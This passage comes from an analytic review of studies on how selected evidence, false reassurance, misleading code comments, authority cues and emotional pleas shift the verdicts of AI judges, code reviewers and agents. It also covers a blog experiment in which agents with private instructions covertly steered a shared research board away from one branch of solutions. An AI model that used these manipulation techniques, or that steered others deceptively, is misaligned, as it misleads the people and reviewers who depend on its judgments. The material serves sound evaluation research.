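The attackers succeeded in 74.4% of cases on average against eight proprietary models and in 70.6% against six open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The "14 LLM families" mentioned in the abstract are actually 14 models from four families. Claude 3 Haiku endorsed the rumour in 91.5% of cases, and the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 42.4%. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 85.5% for the smallest to 65.9% for the largest. Stronger models from the same developers may therefore do better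 than these averages suggest, although even 42% is a poor result because the models could have answered "uncertain".

Hu and colleagues report no rate for the same models reading an ordinary feed, so it is hard to estimate how much of the 74.4% came from selection. The closest thing to a baseline is a weaker attack, tested on one event, in which a single agent did the whole team's work. It succeeded in 26.8% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the full attack. Careful selection and arrangement probably account for most of the effect on that event, but the other five events have no such comparison.

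Some of the successes may not have been deceptions, because a rumour labeled "unverified" could be true, and an analyst who endorsed it would then have been right. Some of the material may also have been false. The attackers' own language model was responsible for rejecting falsehoods, and the published examples suggest that it let some through. One target was the claim that the Germanwings flight vanished from radar at 9:39 UTC, which Hu and colleagues count as false. But the material prepared for the feed gave 9:39 UTC as the time the signal was lost, so if the claim is false, that timestamp must be false or misleading too. For the Sydney siege, the target was the claim that the café held 13 hostages, and the material included a count of 13 people. In both cases the analyst could reach the "false" conclusion by reading the feed literally, without drawing any false inference from true statements.

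Hu and colleagues also conclude that better reasoning makes models easier to mislead. Versions of the open model Qwen trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 endorsed more rumours than the ordinary versions (79.2% versus 67.1% at 7 billion parameters, and 76.8% versus 71.9% at 14 billion). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate by 3.1 points in one model and 4.7 in another, but both figures come from a single event, and the paper gives two different starting rates for one of the models on that event, 74.9% and 77.0%. Among the proprietary models, however, the more capable ones were mostly harder to mislead. The claim may hold for small open models, but the experiment doesn't support it as a general rule.

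Hu and colleagues also tested whether a second layer of review would catch the error, using either a majority vote among the five analysts or an AI judge that could read both the original feed and the analysts' reports. These reviewers accepted the rumour more than 60% of the time, according to the abstract of the version published at ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology. The vote was bound to help little because all five analysts had read the same selected posts. An ideal judge would have treated their five opinions as little more than one piece of evidence.

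### Ranked feeds

Evidence can be one-sided without anyone planning a deception, because search engines and recommendation systems always choose what to show. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, which Rana Muhammad Usman released in May 2026, tested the effect of one-sided feeds on four open models. An agent scrolled through posts for ten turns and then made a decision in response to the same final question each time. Across 2,785 decisions, feeds written to favour one side produced large shifts in what the agents chose.

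In October, Usman (2026) reported a redesigned study in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* and conceded several faults in the original. The feeds in the May version differed in tone, relevance and origin as well as in the side they took, so the shifts couldn't be attributed to selection. Reviewers had also pointed out that the study lacked a baseline without a feed. The new baselines undermined the claim in the original title that steering works particularly well against a model's default choice.

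The October study used a pool of 100 posts about remote work, balanced between the two sides and across four levels of intensity, from calm to inflammatory. Agents read 50 of them and chose between an office-first, a hybrid and a remote-first policy. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, was tested with a balanced selection and with one favouring remote work, and chose remote-first all 50 times after each. After a selection of 40 posts favouring the office and 10 neutral ones, it chose hybrid 34 times out of 50.

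Steering failed in several other tests. Reordering the same 50 posts had no significant effect on Llama. Gemma 4 e4b, a small model from Google, chose hybrid in all 300 trials, whatever it had read, and also chose it every time when it had read nothing.

A wider test covered seven open models and six workplace decisions, each scored 0 for office-first, 1 for hybrid and 2 for remote-first. On the main policy question, answers from IBM's Granite 4 differed by a full point depending on which side's documents it had read. On two questions, Apertus, a Swiss model, shifted 0.85 points towards the side whose documents it had read, but on a third it shifted 0.35 points away. LFM2.5 shifted clearly on only one of the six decisions. Model size alone didn't predict which models would shift.

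A short trial predicted susceptibility fairly well, however. Usman gave each model five documents from one side, then five from the other, and compared its decisions. Among three models held back to test the trial, it flagged nine combinations of model and question as susceptible, and all nine also shifted with 45 different documents. Four of the nine combinations it cleared shifted too, so passing the trial was weak evidence that a model's decisions on a question wouldn't shift.

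GPT-5.6 Sol and two sibling models, running inside OpenAI's Codex agent, responded measurably to the five documents. With 45 documents, none of the 18 combinations of model and question showed a statistically significant shift. Each test had only 20 pairs of runs, and the analysis had to correct for 18 comparisons, so it could have missed moderate effects. Still, nothing in these results resembles the large shifts in the open models.

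One test comes close to measuring whether models correct for selection. Usman added a note saying that an untrusted ranker might have over-represented one viewpoint and that the agent should judge claims on their merits. The note didn't reliably reduce the shift across the seven open models, though with so few models, the test could have detected only a fairly consistent improvement. The note also left out which side the ranker favoured and how strongly, so even an ideal judge could have made only a rough correction. The result suggests that a general warning is a poor substitute for knowing how the selection was made.

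The choice of posts strongly influenced the susceptible models' decisions, but none of these shifts proves that an agent was misled. The question of where employees should work has no right answer to compare the decisions against, and Usman points out that agents are supposed to respond to relevant evidence. An agent that takes its feed as a fair sample of opinion has good reason to move towards the majority view. The posts were also opinions invented by a language model, so the study tests the selection of plausible statements rather than of known facts.

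### Beliefs that an agent starts with

Unlike a judge that only reads what it is given, an agent can look for missing evidence, but this protects it only if it keeps searching. In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion on an unrelated topic changes how agents do their work. They used three small models, GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

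In the first experiment, the researchers argued with an agent about a controversial question, such as whether people should protect their own privacy online without government mandates. In the same conversation, the agent then had to write code or research a different subject on the web. On average, agents that had changed their stance worked only slightly differently from those that had not, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

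A change in a model's stated position was also a poor sign that it had been persuaded. Llama 3.1 8B changed its position and kept the new one in 87% of trials where nobody tried to persuade it, a higher rate than in trials where somebody did. A model's stated belief after an argument may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will do next.

In the second experiment, the prompt told the agent just before the task that it believed the claim, disbelieved it or was neutral, without giving an argument. Agents told they believed the claim made 26.9% fewer searches than neutral agents (an average of 3.18 instead of 4.35) and visited 16.9% fewer distinct pages (4.38 instead of 5.27). The instructions asked for at least five different websites, so many of these agents must have visited too few.

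Agents told that they disbelieved the claim made 4.42 searches, about the same as neutral agents. It's unclear why believing an irrelevant claim should reduce searching when disbelieving it does not. The difference in searches between believers and disbelievers is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), even allowing for the six measures that Jeong and colleagues compared, but it needs repeating on larger models before anyone relies on it. The experiment did not involve selected evidence, but it is relevant here because text placed before a task can make an agent search less, and an agent that searches less depends more on whatever someone chose to show it.

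### A discouraged region on a shared message board

*Civil War for the Truth* (2026), an unreviewed series of posts by the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude, examines selective emphasis in research done by AI agents. The agents worked together on a differential equation with three known families of solutions, or branches: trivial, positive and negative. They posted results to a shared message board and built on one another's findings. Some had private instructions to steer the group away from the negative branch while sounding like careful scientists.

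A deterministic solver scored each attempt in under a second. The score was the residual, which measures how far a proposed solution is from satisfying the equation, with zero for a perfect fit. Remarks on the message board could not change this score, but the experiment tested whether they could still change what the agents submitted.

The most prominent claim is a tipping point. According to bigsnarfdude, honest agents correct the misleading emphasis as long as fewer than 37.5% of the agents are steering, and fail to correct it above that share. The published support is thin:

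| Share of steering agents | Agents in the group | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | Free exploration |
| 12.5% | 8 | Honest agents override the steering |
| 37.5% | 8 | Exploration shifts 9% towards the favoured branch |

The 37.5% figure is three agents out of eight, and the table has no group between that and one out of eight. If there is a tipping point, it could lie anywhere between the two, as bigsnarfdude concedes elsewhere in the same post. The baseline is also hard to compare with the other rows because it had two agents instead of eight.

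The posts cite more than 1,500 experiments, but these appear to be individual calls to the solver, since one run reaches "experiment 47". The posts describe only one run at 37.5% in any detail. In a post on the agents' patterns of reading and writing, bigsnarfdude (2026) reports that one of the three steering agents in that run reached no other agent. The effective share of steering agents was therefore arguably two in eight.

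bigsnarfdude (2026) also describes a run with one steering agent among four, a share of 25%, in which 91% of the information flow started with that agent or passed through it. This fits poorly with the idea that groups are safe below 37.5%. But the 91% measures who read whose notes, and an agent can read a note without changing its plans.

A shift of 9% is small compared with how much similar runs differed. In a post on how the steering broke down, bigsnarfdude (2026) reports three repetitions with a milder message. The steering agent devoted 0%, 12% and 32% of its own experiments to the negative branch, while honest agents usually devoted 30% to 40%. These figures show that an agent with private instructions mostly followed them, but not that its messages misled other agents. *Good Science with Suppression*, another post in the series, claims that the other agents stopped exploring the negative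 branch almost at once, which would be a much larger effect than the 9% shift in the run with three steering agents.

### A surprising result and a missing score

In the third repetition, the steering failed. The steering agent ran a routine check in the region it was supposed to discourage, and the solver returned a nearly perfect solution. Nearby, the agent found a sharp boundary between settings that worked and settings that didn't, and it found that some positive starting values unexpectedly led to negative solutions. It announced a major discovery on the message board and kept exploring the region.

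bigsnarfdude calls this "capture by curiosity" and treats it as a natural defence. It happened once in three repetitions, and the agent that recovered was the one doing the steering, so it isn't evidence that misled agents recover. The second repetition is informative too. There the steering agent also ran a few experiments in the discouraged region, found that they worked normally and carried on steering. Ordinary results already contradicted the warning about unreliable solutions, but they didn't change the agent's behaviour. It took something unexpected, and an agent that rarely visits a region has few chances to find anything unexpected there.

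A separate experiment removed the feedback that showed agents which branch they had found. According to bigsnarfdude, an honest agent began copying the steering agent's wording in its notes but kept exploring everything. The blog concludes that steering works only if agents can check the claims, see that they appear to hold and then act on them.

The three accounts of this experiment don't agree. *Civil War for the Truth* says that agents couldn't tell the branches apart. In the plain-language post, bigsnarfdude writes that agents saw no scores or results, yet still converged on correct solutions. In the post about curiosity, bigsnarfdude writes that removing feedback also ended honest scientific progress. The unchanged behaviour also has a simpler explanation. An agent that can't tell which branch it has found will struggle to avoid one of them, whether or not it believes the warning.

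The experiment is too weak to support its conclusion, which implies that AI judges are safest when they can check nothing. The analysts that Hu and colleagues tested also had no solver, yet they endorsed most of the rumours suggested to them.

### Was the steering message true?

The blog presents these experiments as steering by truth alone, and its opening post says the misleading agents never lied. Part of the steering fits that description because it relied on selective emphasis. The agents accurately reported that residuals were about 100 million times smaller on the trivial branch than on the negative branch, but left out the equally accurate comparison that residuals on the negative and positive branches differed by a factor of only 1.2.

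Other parts of the message are less accurate. In the run with three steering agents, their instructions were to say that the negative branch was unstable in their experience, before they had any experience with it. But bigsnarfdude's post about that run quotes a negative-branch result with a residual of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is effectively zero. The milder version of the message included a prediction that progress on the negative branch would stall early, and the solver's results contradicted that too. In the post about curiosity, bigsnarfdude calls the message a lie that the solver could expose.

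The warning had some basis, since part of the region was difficult: the solver succeeded at a starting value of −0.60 and failed at −0.59. A note that said only this would have been true. *Good Science with Suppression* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) instead defends a message that calls values from −0.5 to −1.0 generally unstable, even though the same post describes −0.9 as valid and as the mirror image of +0.9. Warning about only one side of a symmetrical problem is misleading at best. The experiments therefore mix selected truths with an unsupported generalisation, and they can't show which of the two influenced the agents.

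Independently of these experiments, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner argued in 2020, as bigsnarfdude notes, that a propagandist can mislead a research community more effectively, and at less cost, by selectively sharing genuine results than by fabricating them. The posts also include measurements of activity inside a language model, which concern the possible mechanism rather than the agents' behavior.

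### Results that nobody submitted

Whether or not the message is true, the solver, like every checker of this kind, only tests whether a proposed solution satisfies the equation. If the agents submit 100 solutions from the positive branch, all 100 can pass, and a reviewer who audits the work will find no error in it. Those passes give no information about the negative branch, because the agents submitted nothing from it. The program checks that each submission is a solution, but not that the submissions include every solution.

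The example of the ten tests has the same gap. A program could confirm that the three favourable results are genuine, but the calculation already assumes they are, so the judge's confidence should still be 55% rather than 84%. Checking the submitted results more carefully can't close the gap, because it comes from the seven results the judge never received.

A program can help catch omissions if someone has a list of what the work should cover. The differential equation has three known branches, so a program could count the attempts on each and report that one has none. The security audit lists 20 weaknesses, so a program could compare the summary with that list and name the three it omits. bigsnarfdude proposes a rule that agents must try every known branch before refining any of them.

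Many unverifiable tasks have no such list. bigsnarfdude gives the example of an AI agent that reviews a scientific literature and cites every paper correctly but misses a whole body of relevant work. In another example, an investment agent reads that small drug companies have erratic earnings and leaves them out of its analysis. Its portfolio may perform well for years, but the returns will never show whether the excluded companies would have done better.

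## Can a description of code change what an AI reviewer finds in it?

An AI code reviewer usually has both the code and the author's description of it, so it can compare the two. That makes code review a fairer test of framing than a feed of selected posts.

Security flaws suit such experiments especially well. When developers repair a flaw in public software, they usually publish the repair, and many flaws also get an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A researcher can take the file from just before and just after the repair to get one version with the flaw and one without. The model under test sees a single file and has no answer key or deterministic checker, so these are sealed-answer tasks.

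### Telling the reviewer that the code is safe

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) sampled 250 such pairs from open-source projects. The flaws let attackers run scripts in other people's browsers, alter database queries, or make C programs read or write outside their allotted memory. Three of the flawed files were empty placeholders, leaving 497 of the 500 files. The median file had 707 lines, and the median repair changed only five.

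Six models reviewed every file under five versions of the prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. One version was neutral. Two suggested that the code was flawed, one mildly and the other strongly by naming a type of flaw. Two suggested that it was secure, one mildly and the other strongly by saying it was free of a specific type of flaw. The strong reassurance had by far the largest effect. The table below gives each model's discrimination (detection minus false alarms) under the neutral prompt and the strong reassurance.

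| Model | Flawed / fixed files flagged, neutral prompt | Discrimination | Flawed / fixed files flagged, strong reassurance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% / 96.8% | 0.4 points | 3.6% / 2.0% | 1.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% / 68.4% | 0.0 points | 8.5% / 5.2% | 3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% / 95.2% | 1.6 points | 53.8% / 49.2% | 4.6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% / 92.8% | 2.7 points | 79.4% / 66.4% | 13.0 points |
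| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% / 95.7% | 1.7 points | 75.5% / 54.9% | 20.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% / 88.0% | 7.7 points | 88.8% / 71.2% | 17.6 points |

GPT-4o-mini could not tell the flawed versions from the fixed ones under either prompt. It flagged nearly every file under the neutral prompt and approved nearly every file under the reassuring one. Its detection rate alone makes it look like a good reviewer that one sentence ruined, because that rate leaves out false alarms on the fixed files.

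Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed more flaws when reassured, but its false alarms fell by more than its detections did, so its discrimination rose from 1.7 to 20.6 points. Much of that rise comes from how discrimination is measured, because a judge that flags 95.7% of fixed files can't score above 4.3 points. On d′, which is less affected by this ceiling, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.23 to 0.57 and Opus 4.5 from 0.54 to 0.66. With about 250 files of each kind, rises of that size could be chance. The safest reading is that reassurance greatly raised the threshold for flagging a file and did no clear harm to discrimination.

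Under the neutral prompt, an alarm from Sonnet 4.5 multiplies the odds that a file has the known flaw by 97.4/95.7, or 1.02, so it is almost useless as evidence. Under the reassuring prompt, the factor is 1.38. With that same prompt, an approval from GPT-4o-mini multiplies the odds by 0.98, so it provides almost no evidence that the file is safe.

The other prompts had smaller effects. Mild reassurance lowered detection by less than two points in four of the models, but by 23 points in GPT-4o-mini and 54 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suggesting a flaw changed little in most models, because they were already flagging almost everything. Opus 4.5's drop of 6.9 points under strong reassurance was not statistically significant once Alexopoulos and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They ran each prompt only once per file, so the study does not measure how many verdicts would have changed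 by chance.

The strong reassurance made a claim about the code that was false for the flawed files and true for most or all of the fixed ones, so it wasn't pure framing either. It also named a type of flaw, which may have led the models to check for it.

### What the reviewers had found

A reviewer can correctly call a file flawed without finding the actual flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the explanation behind every correct verdict on a flawed file with the published repair. Under the neutral prompt, the explanation identified the actual flaw in 42.4% of Sonnet 4.5's detections and 54.0% of Opus 4.5's, and the rest described a different problem. Under strong reassurance, the shares that identified the actual flaw rose to 58.5% and 61.5%.

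Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives a better measure of how reassurance affected the models' ability to find flaws. Sonnet 4.5 named the known flaw in about 41% of the flawed files under the neutral prompt and 44% under the reassuring one, and Opus 4.5 in about 52% and 55%. By this measure, reassurance did not make the two Claude 4.5 models worse at finding the known flaws. They mostly dropped complaints that had not identified those flaws. GPT-4o-mini did lose its ability to find flaws, naming only 8 of 247 when reassured.

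The alarms on fixed files need a similar correction, because a file without one known flaw can still have others. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 of these alarms and found that about a quarter overall, and 57.5% of those from Opus 4.5, pointed to real bugs that developers later repaired. If that sample is representative, Opus 4.5 raised false alarms on about 37% of the fixed files, rather than the uncorrected 88%. The most common mistakes behind the false alarms were overlooking a safety check already in the code and misstating how the code behaves.

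The discrimination figures in the table therefore measure only whether a model's yes-or-no verdict distinguishes a file with a particular flaw from the same file without it. A good reviewer could score badly if both versions contain other bugs. The figures still help separate a threshold shift from a change in discrimination, but they understate the strongest models' ability to find bugs.

### Who wrote it, what the task is called, and what an earlier check found

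Besides any assurance that the code is safe, real review prompts often name the author, state the purpose of the review and report the results of earlier checks. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied these three things while keeping the code the same. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test material was 435 flawed C and C++ functions, their 435 harmless counterparts, and 2,212 flawed functions in Java and Python.

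Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version. One cue presented the code's author as either a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Another described the review as either confirming that the code follows secure-coding guidelines or looking for violations of them. A third gave the result of an earlier automated analysis, which had labeled the code either safe or vulnerable. The researchers also tested a second wording of each cue to check that the results didn't depend on one phrase.

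Each effect is the difference in detection rate between the two versions, divided by the rate under a neutral prompt. Averaged over models, languages and wordings, the effect was 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. At 33.2%, a model that catches 60 of 100 flaws under a neutral prompt would catch about 20 more with the alarming version than with the reassuring one. This figure compares two slanted prompts, so it is usually larger than the shift either would cause alone.

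Task framing was the only cue that pushed every model in the expected direction. Its second wording kept the task the same but added a sentence about consequences, saying either that approving safe code prevents delays or that missing a flaw can cause a breach. On the C and C++ functions, detection differed between these two versions by 13.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21.5 for GPT-5.2 and 36.3 for LLaMA 4 Maverick. On average, nearly all of this gap came from the sentence about delays, which lowered detection to 25 points below the neutral framing. The warning about breaches changed almost nothing, perhaps because the models already treated a missed flaw as the worse mistake.

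The author's stated reputation had less predictable effects. The open models detected more flaws when the author was described as junior or inexperienced. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall detection rate changed by less than one point, but it caught 12 flaws only when the author was described as junior and 15 others only when the author was described as senior. GPT-5.2 mostly reversed the expected pattern, catching 23 flaws only when told that an expert had written the code and 5 only when told that a junior developer had. The share of flawed functions it flagged also fell by about 9 points when it was told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable. An attacker who claims expert authorship to avoid scrutiny could therefore lead some models to catch more flaws.

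### The threshold moves more than the judgment

Across all combinations of model, cue and wording, Shahriar and colleagues found that false alarms rose and fell with detection, by 0.994 points for each point of detection. Precision, the share of flagged functions that were flawed, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. Half of the functions in this part of the test were flawed, so flagging at random would give a precision of 0.50.

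Shahriar and colleagues argue that the cues make a model more or less likely to label code "vulnerable" without improving its analysis. GPT-5.2's explanations support this. It flagged nine flawed functions only when told that an expert had written them, but it correctly identified the flaw in just two.

However, the near-perfect match between detection and false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model can barely tell a flawed function from its repaired version, anything that makes it flag more of one will make it flag more of the other. The result shows that the cues didn't help such a model tell the two apart, but it leaves open whether a reviewer that could already do so would still manage it when given the cues.

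Some of the shifts may also be reasonable, for example if junior developers really do write more flawed code. Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection would not raise false alarms, since harmless code has no flaw to find. That is true if the reviewer can tell by looking harder whether code is flawed, but a reviewer who remains unsure and has good reason to think flaws more likely will flag more code, both flawed and harmless. The sentences about delays and breaches are harder to assess, because the consequences they describe apply to every review. They give no information about the code, though a model could reasonably take them as a hint about which mistake the user fears more.

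### Flaws that take reasoning to see

Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common kinds of flaw into two groups. Flaws in the first group have a visible signature, such as releasing the same piece of memory twice. A reviewer can find flaws in the second group only by reasoning about what the program will do, for example whether it could ever divide by zero.

The cues generally had 1.3 to 2 times as much effect on detection of flaws that require reasoning as on detection of flaws with a visible signature. Changing the author's reputation moved detection by an average of 17.0 points for the first group and 8.6 points for the second. The earlier verdict moved it by 16.8 and 10.5 points, and calling the task a check for compliance or a search for violations moved it by 23.2 and 18.0 points. The exception was the sentence about delays, which lowered detection so much that the effect was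 about equal for both groups.

Flaws that require reasoning probably leave the model less certain, so framing can change its verdict more easily. With a neutral prompt, the four models for which Shahriar and colleagues give averages detected about 91% of flaws with a visible signature and 79% of the others. Part of the difference in framing effects may be that a model already at 91% has little room to improve. Still, the difference is a reason to expect larger framing effects on open tasks, where a reviewer rarely has a visible signature to rely on.

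### Comments inside the code

The author can also make claims in code comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how such comments affect AI judges that decide whether a program does what a task requires. It used 200 beginner-level competition problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each problem. Six judges from 2024 and early 2025 assessed the programs without any tests to run.

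Comments that merely declared the code correct had especially strong effects, as did comments that misdescribed the program's purpose. The results on Python programs for two of the judges were as follows.

| Judge | Comment | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 63.1% | 15.3% | 47.8 points |
| GPT-4o | Declares the code correct | 51.0% | 7.8% | 43.2 points |
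| GPT-4o | Misdescribes the task | 82.5% | 39.5% | 43.0 points |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | None | 83.5% | 51.0% | 32.5 points |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | Declares the code correct | 58.1% | 16.7% | 41.4 points |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | Misdescribes the task | 93.0% | 75.5% | 17.5 points |

These judges could already tell correct programs from incorrect ones, so the experiment could test whether framing weakens that ability, which the security studies mostly couldn't. GPT-4o's threshold for accepting programs moved in both directions, while its discrimination fell by less than 5 points. Misdescribing the task did more damage on Java programs, where it reduced the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted by 26.7 points, the largest drop for that judge, and lowered its discrimination from 49.8 to 38.3 points.

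LLaMA 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 66% to 71% when a comment declared the code correct, even though the comment appeared on both correct and incorrect programs and so carried no information. Without the comment, the model was too strict and rejected half of the correct programs. The comment made it more lenient.

Some changes affected judges' verdicts without making any claim. Replacing meaningful variable names with random letters usually made judges more willing to accept a program. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate for wrong Python programs from 63.5% to 46.7%. Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This roughly halved the average distortion on wrong programs but helped less on correct ones, and it lowered accuracy on programs without misleading cues from 71.6% to 66.8%.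 Gemini did not run the tests, so it still had no deterministic checker.

### A null result on security comments

By contrast, Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that comments falsely presenting insecure code as safe had little effect on whether models detected the flaws. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs, each with one planted flaw, first without comments and then with misleading ones. Detection fell by one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and by about one for GPT-5.2, and it did not change for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all eight models, the changes ranged from a 4-point drop to a 5-point rise, and none was statistically significant. More elaborate comments were no more effective than simple ones.

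The result is firmest for the strongest commercial models. Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on only one program out of 100. The three open models changed many more verdicts, but the changes cancelled out. Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 flaws it had previously found and found 11 it had previously missed, so its detection rate fell by one point. Thornton ran each prompt once, at a temperature that allows some randomness, so it is impossible to tell how many of these changes the comments caused. With 23 changed verdicts, the margin of error for Llama is about 9 points either way, and a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

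Every program in the test was flawed, so the study could not measure false alarms. A model that flagged all code as flawed could score well with or without comments. However, Thornton gave credit only if the answer contained a keyword for the particular type of flaw, which makes indiscriminate flagging a less likely explanation for the high scores.

That scoring rule also helps to reconcile Thornton's result with the experiment on 497 files, in which the two Claude 4.5 models withdrew many verdicts of "flawed" when reassured but named the known flaw about as often as before. Both studies suggest that recent strong models usually still report a specific flaw they have recognised, but are more easily persuaded to drop a general suspicion of a file. The programs also differed in length. Thornton's typically had 15 to 60 lines, so flaws were easier to spot.

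Newer models alone don't easily explain why Thornton's results differ from those of Moon and colleagues. In the Moon study, a comment declaring the code correct shifted LLaMA 3.1 70B's results by more than 20 points, while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B showed no net shift in Thornton's test. The difference in tasks probably matters more. Many of the security flaws planted in Thornton's test followed well-known patterns, whereas a wrong answer to a programming problem can look normal until someone works through an example.

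Thornton proposes a broader explanation, that models resist manipulation better when the question has a verifiable answer, and cites an earlier study of AI-written peer reviews in which hidden text pushed scores to the maximum. That study used hidden instructions rather than misleading descriptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate verifiability. The explanation is consistent with cues having a greater effect on flaws that require reasoning, but a proper test would apply the same kind of misleading claim to tasks with and without verifiable answers.

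### Asking for a repair

AI reviewers also reject correct code, even without a description meant to reassure them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. In one prompt, they asked only whether the program met the requirement. In a second, they also asked for an explanation, and in a third, they asked the model to explain and repair any program it rejected.

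On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs under the simplest prompt, 58.5% when it had to explain itself and 73.2% when it also had to offer repairs. It accepted four faulty programs under the simplest prompt and none under the longest, but the longest prompt also made it reject 77 more correct ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and faulty programs therefore fell from 71 points to 27. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose much less, from 26.2% to 36.0%.

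Jin and Chen attribute this to deeper auditing, which makes a model more likely to find fault. But their prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so unless the models ignored that order, they decided before writing one. The instruction to repair a rejected program may instead have worked as framing, by suggesting that there was probably something to repair. The effect wasn't universal, since Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict (31.1%, down from 35.9%) and more only when it also had to repair the programs it rejected (48.8%).

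When the models rejected correct programs, the reasons they gave were mostly that the logic was faulty (48%) or that the program failed to meet a requirement, which the task did not in fact contain (14%). They rarely complained about style. Such a rejection gives the program's author a specific, plausible account of a fault that doesn't exist.

This tendency to reject code affects how to interpret the other experiments. If a reviewer already flags nearly everything, an alarming description can add few flags. A reassuring description can look harmful or helpful, depending on whether the researcher counts missed flaws or false alarms. If a study includes only flawed code, every flag that reassurance removes counts as a missed flaw, even if the same reassurance would prevent false alarms on many correct programs.

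### Reviewers with access to the whole project

The experiments described so far gave models only code and a prompt. Review tools used in practice can also see which lines a contributor wants to change, search the rest of the project and read its history. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two of these tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the commercial service CodeRabbit, on isolated copies of 20 real projects. Each of the 33 proposed changes reintroduced a known flaw by reverting its fix.

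When the description only listed the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit's three approvals came from a bug in its software, and it rejected those changes too when the researchers simulated a fix. The researchers then added blunt reassurance modelled on three of the cues from Moon and colleagues, in every combination, for 264 tests in total. Only one rejection became an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five repeat reviews.

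Blunt reassurance sometimes backfired. Claude Code approved one change with a plain description but rejected the same change when the description misstated its purpose, because the code did the opposite of what was described. In other cases, the reviewer treated an appeal to expertise as a reason for suspicion.

Claude Code ran on the same Claude 4.5 models that had withdrawn many alarms in the test on 497 files, so the setting must account for much of the difference. Noticing that a change removes a safety check is far easier than noticing that a check is missing from 700 lines of code. The project's history may also contain the original repair and the reasons for it. Finally, the reassurance came from the contributor, whose claims a reviewer has reason to doubt, whereas in the earlier test it was part of the request. The experiment doesn't show which of these factors mattered most. All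 33 changes were harmful, so the high rejection rates don't show how often the tools would reject a sound change.

More persuasive descriptions got most of the known flaws approved, and hiding the descriptions and comments from the reviewer restored detection in most of those cases. Tests with crude, fixed wording therefore overestimate how well these tools resist a determined author. Thornton's null result may overestimate this resistance too, because those comments were also written in advance and never adapted to the reviewer's replies.

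## Do AI systems that assess policies, cases and plans yield to framing?

A lender that requires a credit score of at least 680 should refuse an applicant who scores 672, however moving the applicant's letter. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether AI judges follow rules like this when an applicant pleads for an exception. The judges almost always followed them, which makes this study the strongest evidence that framing has limits.

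Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases, three each about loans, emergency-room triage and students' grade appeals. Every case came with written rules and with facts that settled it. For example, a patient with a blood-oxygen level below 92% had to get priority. The researchers then added either an emotional plea or a neutral passage of about the same length. In a third version, they changed a decisive fact, such as by raising the credit score from 672 to 700, to check that the models would change a decision when they should.

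Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, gave 16,564 usable answers. On average, the plea changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. Intense pleas had no more effect than mild ones. Chun and Elkins matched answers to the two texts, and 2.9% of the pairs differed. Of these, 88 moved towards approval and 106 away from it, which looks like chance. There was no gap between the two conditions even though some of the neutral passages also asked for a decision strictly according to the rules, which should have widened any gap.

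In the loan and triage cases, the models responded correctly to the changed fact 97% to 100% of the time, so they weren't simply repeating the same answer. In two of the grade appeals, they responded correctly only 44% and 55% of the time. Ignoring the plea is weaker evidence that the models resist framing in those two cases, because they often failed to respond to real evidence too.

### Taking the protections away

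The rules given to the models made personal stories inadmissible, and the prompt separated the plea from the facts. Chun and Elkins removed these protections one at a time to see whether they explained the result.

| Rule against personal stories | Position of the plea | Change in approvals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Separate from the facts | −0.8 points | −4.3 to +2.6 |
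| Removed | Separate from the facts | −0.3 points | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Kept | Among the facts | +1.1 points | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Removed | Among the facts | +2.4 points | −1.1 to +5.8 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Chun and Elkins conclude that the models didn't need to be told to ignore the plea. They are probably right about large effects, but the last row is compatible with a rise of nearly 6 points, which would matter to a lender.

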